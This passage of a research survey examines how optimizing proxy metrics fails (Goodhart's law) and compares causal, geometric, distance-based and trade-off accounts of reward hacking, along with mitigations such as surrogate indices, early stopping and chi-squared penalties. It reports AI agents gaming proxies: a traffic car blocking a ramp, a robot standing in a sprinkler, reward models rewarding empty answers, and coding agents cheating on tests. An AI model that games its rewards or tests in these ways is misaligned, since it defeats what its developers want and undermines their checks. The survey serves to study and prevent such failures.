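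Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 0.3 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading, the estimated effect on the graduation rate is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. Treatment must be as good as random, and the relationship between short-term and long-term results must be the same in both datasets. The treatment must also affect the long-term result only through the short-term results, which was Prentice's last criterion. This assumption could fail if, for instance, smaller classes improve pupils' social skills in ways that test scores don't capture. The two datasets can't test it, because neither includes both the treatment and the long-term result.

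Using more surrogates makes the assumption more plausible, just as the number, size and strength of the nails together formed a bottleneck when the number alone did not. Athey and colleagues tested their method on GAIN, a Californian job-assistance programme with nine years of records. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using data from three others. With six quarters of data, their estimate came close to the true long-term effect on employment, and its standard errors were 35% smaller than those from waiting the full nine years.

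In a test in *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026), two quarters were not enough. Assuming that early effects would last also failed in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026), where the average effect over the first eight years fell outside the confidence interval for the effect in the ninth. GAIN is a favourable case, though, because early employment is a version of the final outcome. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), the method overestimates the long-term effect when the surrogates and the outcome share a hidden cause, even if the whole effect passes through the surrogates.

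### Proxies that worked in past experiments

Technology companies run thousands of A/B tests, which are experiments that show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. Each test measures a change's effect on both the proxy and the goal. If these effects have been correlated across many tests, the proxy is probably a good predictor of how similar changes will affect the goal, whatever the causal graph.

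Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in a new test and the true effect on the goal:

quality = ρ/√(1 + noise/signal)

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and the true effects on the goal. The signal is the variance of the true effects on the proxy across tests, and the noise is the variance of the measurement error in the new test.

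The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. Suppose one proxy has a ρ of 0.8 and three times as much noise as signal, and another has a ρ of 0.5 and a fifth as much noise as signal. Their qualities are 0.40 and 0.46, so the second is better. A test with ten times as many users cuts the noise to a tenth. The qualities rise to 0.70 and 0.50, so the first proxy is then better.

Tripuraneni and colleagues applied this to 307 tests of a recommendation system. On held-out tests, their weighted combination of three metrics had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method and 0.258 for the best single metric. The improvement was modest, and even the best proxy correlated only weakly with the true effect.

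Chance differences between test groups can bias estimates of ρ. Heavy users of a service click more and also stay subscribed for longer. If one group in a test happens to include more heavy users, both clicks and retention will be higher in that group, even if the new version had no effect on either. Across many small tests, these accidents can make clicks look like an excellent proxy for retention, even though more clickbait raises clicks without keeping subscribers. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, 2024) shows that having many experiments doesn't remove this bias when the effects are weak.

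Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, avoid the bias by splitting the users in each test. They use one part to choose the winning version and the other to measure how the winner affects the goal, so chance differences in the first part don't carry over to the second.

They used this method on 123 past tests at Netflix to compare rules for deciding which changes to launch. The best new rule used a better proxy and would have increased the total gain in the company's main long-term metric by an estimated 33%. The p-value was between 0.07 and 0.09, so the evidence was suggestive at best, but the change was easy to make and Netflix adopted it.

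A proxy can also lead to the right decision most of the time and still miss many good changes. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days in 200 Netflix tests. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time, but the predictions identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day results supported launching. High overall agreement is easier to achieve if most changes make no clear difference.

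*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop where experts from 15 online platforms and four universities discussed these methods. Participants preferred proxies learned from experiments to those learned from ordinary user data, but few companies have enough long experiments to learn from. They thought it rare for a change to help in the short run but hurt in the long run, though changes to content quality were one of the exceptions. When Facebook removed some of its quality filters, including one for clickbait, for a random group of users, the group was more active after a month but less active after two years.

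### Rewriting one attribute of an answer

Developers can run a quicker kind of experiment on a reward model, because it will score any text they give it. Suppose they want to know whether it rewards positive sentiment. Comparing its average scores for positive and negative reviews would also measure the effect of typos if the negative reviews contain more of them.

A better test is to have a language model rewrite each review with the opposite sentiment and change nothing else. But language models tend to correct typos too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) solves this by rewriting each text twice.

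Suppose a negative review with typos scores 2. The model makes it positive, which adds 1 to the score, and corrects the typos, which adds 0.5, so the new version scores 3.5. The model then makes the review negative again without putting the typos back, and this version scores 2.5. The first rewrite scores 1.5 more than the original, but that difference includes the effect of correcting the typos. It scores 1 more than the second rewrite, which is the effect of sentiment alone.

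Reber and colleagues prove that the average of these differences is unbiased if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. Typos probably meet the first condition, but length often won't, because making an answer more informative tends to add words and making it less informative tends to remove them. These changes in length don't cancel, so the test would attribute to informativeness some of the reward that is due to length.

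Unlike the training methods that used rewritten answers to improve a reward model, this method only diagnoses one. It measures the attribute's effect on M but not on G, so to find out whether the attribute is a bypass, a developer also has to check whether the rewrites made the answers better. In mathematics or programming, a trusted answer checker may make this possible. For general advice, it usually means asking people, who may have the same biases as the reward model.

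### Levers that nobody tried

All these tests measure the effects of particular interventions, and a stronger optimizer may find different ones. A participant in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues gave the example of a company that finds that users who are active after 7 days tend to be active after 60, and that past changes which raised one figure also raised the other. The company could then raise the 7-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days. No past experiment did this, so the old relationship is weak evidence of whether users will still be active on day 60.

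Past experiments also contain few extreme changes. Sigerson and colleagues note that companies usually stop a test early if its effects are very large, whether good or bad, so the long experiments mostly involve smaller effects. A strong optimizer is likely to cause changes beyond that range.

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, recommends "pre-gaming", which means imagining how people could game a metric before anyone uses it. For example, a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more might plan to give marks for asking them. After a few minutes of pre-gaming, the teacher should realize that students will ask pointless questions and waste the class's time.

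Pre-gaming takes little effort and is worth doing, but it finds only the ways of raising the score that someone thinks to try. The process reward model that Cheng and colleagues used gave high scores to "Thank you" and to empty answers. A developer could have rewritten thousands of solutions to make them longer, clearer or more confident without discovering this, because every rewrite would still have contained some mathematics.

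## Does causal position predict failure better than rival explanations?

Finding a proxy's causal position is hard work, and a designer could skip it if something simpler predicted failure just as well. Several researchers have explained proxy failure without a causal graph, based on how the proxy and the true reward rank policies, the angle between the two rewards, how far a policy departs from familiar behaviour, or what the proxy leaves out.

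### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a goal hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and raising the proxy can never lower the goal.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives the robot 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

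The first proxy also becomes hackable if the robot can randomize which rooms it cleans. If it cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, its proxy reward and true reward are both 0.6. If it cleans the attic half the time and the kitchen every time, its proxy reward falls to 0.5 but its true reward rises to 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function has a direction of change in these frequencies that raises expected reward fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other, and the set of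 all policies has room for that change. Restricting the set to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because it still has room for small changes.

For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues found that useful unhackable proxies always exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by excluding sets whose frequencies all lie on one line. With two policies, for example, a second reward function can only rank them in the same order as the first, in the opposite order, or equally.

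The theorem fits the no-bypass conditions well. An effect proxy with no bypass and a constant slope rises and falls with the goal on average, so the two rank all policies identically. The same is true of a cause proxy that is a bottleneck. The inspector's pass mark had no bypass, but its slope was not constant, and it was hackable.

But the theorem puts almost every real proxy in the same class, so it can't help a designer choose between them. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. For example, a dishwashing reward counts as hackable if there is a policy that solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find that policy.

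### Angles and walls

Suppose a plumber can divide up to ten hours a day between working carefully and charming customers, and now spends two hours on each. Only careful work improves the repairs, so quality equals the number of careful hours. One rating system gives 1 point for each careful hour and 2 for each hour spent charming customers. A second system reverses these weights.

A steepest-ascent optimizer adds hours in proportion to the points they earn. Under the first system, the day is full at 4 careful hours and 6 charming ones. The optimizer can then gain points only by replacing careful hours with charming ones, so quality rises from 2 to 4 and then falls to 0. Under the second system, the day is full at 6 careful hours and 4 charming ones. The optimizer then replaces charming hours with careful ones, so quality rises from 2 to 6 and then to 10.

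Both systems have the same causal graph, in which charm can raise the rating without better repairs. The graph doesn't show that only the first rating will ruin repairs, but the angles do. If the goal and the ratings are drawn as arrows, the first rating is 63 degrees from the goal and the second is 27. The limit on hours acts as a wall, and the direction straight into it is 45 degrees from the goal. Raising a rating by moving along the wall lowers quality when that direction lies between the goal and the rating, which is true only for the first. In Baker's model of pay, the goal fell only if the angle between it and the proxy was above 90 degrees, but a wall can make it fall at a smaller angle.

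*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) uses this geometry to explain why the true reward often rises and then falls during training. The action frequencies that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy through the solid until it reaches a face, then along that face. Each new face changes the policy's direction, and any of these changes may begin to lower the true reward. Further optimization makes this more likely, because the proxy reward increases less per unit of distance as training continues.

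Researchers tested proxies in small simulated worlds, making each one by mixing the true reward with another random reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 experiments, the true reward finished below its peak. The researchers didn't build the proxies as causes or effects of the goal, so this rise and fall doesn't require a particular causal position. The rate depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for proxies that people design.

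They also derived a rule for when to stop training. The designer sets θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the goal. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its steepest possible gain. For the second rating system, the steepest gain is 2.24 points per unit, so an angle of 27 degrees gives a threshold of 1. Moving along the wall gains only 0.71 per unit, so the rule stops training with quality at 6, although continuing would have raised it to 10.

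The rule is cautious because it has to protect every goal within the angle. A goal worth 3 per careful hour and 4 per charming hour is also 27 degrees from this rating, and its value would have fallen along the wall. A designer who knew that charm has no effect on repairs could rule out that goal and keep optimizing, so causal knowledge can recover some of what the rule gives up.

In the experiments, stopping early prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, with smaller losses at smaller angles. If the real angle is larger than θ, the policy may do as badly as one trained without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the amount of data behind a learned reward.

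### Staying near familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the observation that people trust a proxy because it matches the goal in behaviour they have seen. They choose a base policy, such as one that imitates human drivers, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations that arise under this policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy.

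In their traffic simulation, the proxy is the average speed of all cars and the goal is a short average commute. In ordinary driving, faster traffic usually means shorter commutes. But a car trained on this proxy learned to stop on a motorway ramp and block everyone behind it, which let the motorway traffic go faster while the cars on the ramp never arrived.

They prove a lower bound on the change in the goal, which holds if the new policy visits only situations that the base policy sometimes visits:

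gain in goal ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the proxy and the goal. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions have moved from the base policy's. The bound comes from subtracting r times the goal from the proxy. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), and a policy change with divergence χ² can raise its average by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must have come from the goal.

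The bound can partly detect a bypass without using causal arrows. Suppose ratings are an effect of quality, both are normally distributed, and r is 0.8. The table compares three ways of raising the average rating, assuming each shifts the distribution without changing its shape.

| Method | Actual gain in quality, ratings up 0.1 | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain in quality, ratings up 1 | Guaranteed gain |
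|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select plumbers by rating | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Buy better tools | 0.125 | 0.03 | 1.25 | −0.21 |
| Give customers gifts | 0 | about 0 | 0 | −1.66 |

For a small rise in ratings, the bound guarantees a gain from selection and from tools but not from gifts, which make χ² larger by breaking the usual relationship between ratings and quality. For a big rise, the bound doesn't guarantee a gain even from tools, which help most. An owner who knows the causal graph can still keep buying tools, because the graph shows that they improve quality.

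These figures assume that χ² covers quality as well as ratings. If the owner measured the shift in ratings alone, all three methods would look identical, and she would expect a gain of at least 0.05 from gifts. The theorem would still hold, because it applies only when the recorded states and actions determine the goal. But a designer usually needs a proxy because the goal is hard to record, so she needs some knowledge of what causes the goal to check this condition.

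Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that penalizes χ². The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies choose in each state, while theirs also compares the states the policies reach. The table gives the median true reward from five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
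|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The insulin task shows why the states matter. Its proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step barely changes its actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range. In a fifth task, chatbot training, the two kinds of comparison are equivalent, and χ² did only slightly better than KL (16.94 against 16.81).

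The method worked for proxies in different causal positions. A car's speed is a cause of its commute time, while the tomato robot's proxy is an effect with a bypass, because standing in a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered. This is good evidence that distance from the base policy matters whatever the proxy's position. However, each figure uses the penalty strength that worked best, which a designer can't identify without the true reward. Staying close to the base policy can also limit improvement. In the pandemic task, the penalized policy gained about 1 point over the base policy, while training on the true reward gained almost 10.

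Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider every goal that has the assumed correlation with the proxy and train the policy against the worst of them. This gives a tighter bound, which in the plumbing example raises the guarantee for the smaller amount of selection from 0.05 to 0.076, close to the actual 0.08. Their policies also had better worst-case returns than the earlier method's. But nothing limits how bad the worst goal can be in situations that the base policy never visits, so the approach offers no guarantee for a lever that nobody has used. A causal graph can at least show what using that lever would affect.

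### What the proxy leaves out

In the 2026 paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, philosopher Sven Neth explains failure by trade-offs. Neth builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem that full optimization drives every attribute missing from the proxy to its lowest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for this to be a disaster, compactness, doesn't ensure a loss if the attributes can't fall very far, and it excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get.

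Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Full optimization must then leave things worse than they were at the start. The earlier recommender system meets this condition because it starts with a total of 17.6, and the best possible total with no content diversity is 17.3. If it had started at 14, it would have failed the condition, and full optimization would have left it slightly better off, at 14.1.

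Neth extends this to proxies that merely correlate with the goal, arguing that the correlation disappears because the optimizer takes resources away from whatever the proxy omits. The trade-off and causal accounts can differ here. In the common-cause model, setting the proxy M leaves the goal G unchanged, whereas under Neth's assumptions, maximizing M drives G to its minimum. Which prediction holds depends on whether M and G compete for resources. Pushing up a barometer needle uses nothing that the weather needs, so the causal prediction is correct in that case. But when a department rewards the number of papers, writing more of them leaves less time for each, and their quality may fall.

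Competition for resources also can't explain the failure of a drug like torcetrapib, which lowered LDL and separately raised blood pressure. Neth's results describe only the long run and don't estimate how soon the decline begins. Neth also points out that even when someone notices a decline, it can be hard to tell whether the optimization caused it. A causal graph helps by suggesting which paths to check.

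### Predictions that can be combined

These accounts mostly predict different things. Causal position predicts which levers will open a gap between the proxy and the goal, while angles, tails and distance help predict how soon the gap will matter and how large it will get. With the two rating systems, the owner needs the graph to learn that charm is a bypass, and the geometry to learn that the second system still works despite it.

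The experiments don't show which account predicts best. Karwowski and colleagues varied the angle, and Laidlaw and colleagues varied the penalty on distance, but neither varied causal position while holding their own measure fixed. The experiments with blocks and apples removed a causal arrow, and tampering fell sharply, but they didn't measure angles. A fair comparison would use a cause proxy, an effect proxy and a common-cause proxy with the same correlation, and give an optimizer the same set of actions for each.

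None of the accounts explains every failure. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that an agent with the right reward but an imperfect model of the world can still prefer the worse of two policies, a problem that fixing the proxy would not solve. It also proves that this problem is nearly unavoidable over large sets of policies.

### Objections to causal position

A proxy's causal position depends partly on what the optimizer can change. The number of nails was a safe proxy for choosing how many machines to run, but not for choosing the mould. The causal account therefore predicts little until someone lists what the optimizer can change. Its rivals also depend on what the optimizer can do, since the reachable policies determine where the walls are and the base policy determines the distance. With that list, the causal account makes predictions specific enough to test. For example,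 it correctly predicts that hiding the tests from a coding agent will reduce cheating.

Causal position also depends on how finely someone divides the variables. In the traffic simulation, each car's speed determines how long its journey takes, so the full list of speeds is a bottleneck, but the average speed is not. If ten cars are driving at 40 miles an hour, and one stops while the other nine speed up to 60, the average rises to 54 even though the stopped car never finishes its journey. A graph with a single node called "speed" hides this problem. The best remedy is to split a node whenever two levers move it by the same amount but affect the goal differently. This gives a clear rule for how much detail to include, but applying it requires knowing the levers.

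Many proxies hold several causal positions at once, so it is better to classify each path than the proxy as a whole. The plumber's rating, for example, also helps cause next year's repairs. Suppose a gift raises the rating by 1, the higher rating brings extra customers, and the practice gained from serving them raises next year's quality by 0.1. The gift is then a bypass for this year's goal and a weak lever on next year's. If the model is linear, the effects along each path add up, so the predictions hold even when the three labels don't fit the proxy.

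The most serious objection is that a cause can fail at extreme values while every arrow in the causal diagram stays the same. Practice improves a plumber's repairs, but practising sixteen hours a day may make them worse. Mateusz, in a post based on Justin Shovelain's ideas, replies that a causal model also specifies how strongly each variable responds to its causes and how the random influences behave. Someone can therefore be wrong about the arrows, the responses or the randomness, and extremal failures are errors about the responses.

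On this view, every Goodhart failure comes from misunderstanding causal relationships. That is a reasonable way to define a complete causal model, but it makes the claim true almost by definition, and prediction now depends mostly on the functions and the noise. Causal position is still useful in a narrower way, because a designer needs to know that practice affects repairs before asking how much, and the arrows are often easier to learn than the exact curve.

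*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* also criticizes Garrabrant's four-part taxonomy as loose, arguing that the regressional kind isn't Goodhart's law at all. If a seven-foot basketball player is better on average than one who is 6 feet 3, height is as good a measure of ability among tall players as it was before selection. The post also calls the adversarial category too broad. Because that category refers to agents while the others refer to statistics, it is hard to show that the four don't overlap or that they cover every case.

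David Manheim replied in a comment on the post that his paper with Garrabrant had already described the adversarial category as less clear than the others. He added that all multi-agent failures are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. The adversarial category therefore describes who causes a failure, which is compatible with a causal description of how it happens.

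Mateusz tries to translate all four categories into causal diagrams, but the regressional one translates poorly. The translation treats the noise as a bypass, a direct connection from the intervention to the measure. In the plumbing firm, luck misled an owner who only selected, and no lever affected that luck. A diagram of interventions can't represent this failure because nobody intervened.

The looseness matters less for prediction than for classification. To predict how gifts will affect ratings and repairs, the owner has to estimate ΔM and ΔG for gifts, and her estimate is the same whether she calls the result causal or adversarial.
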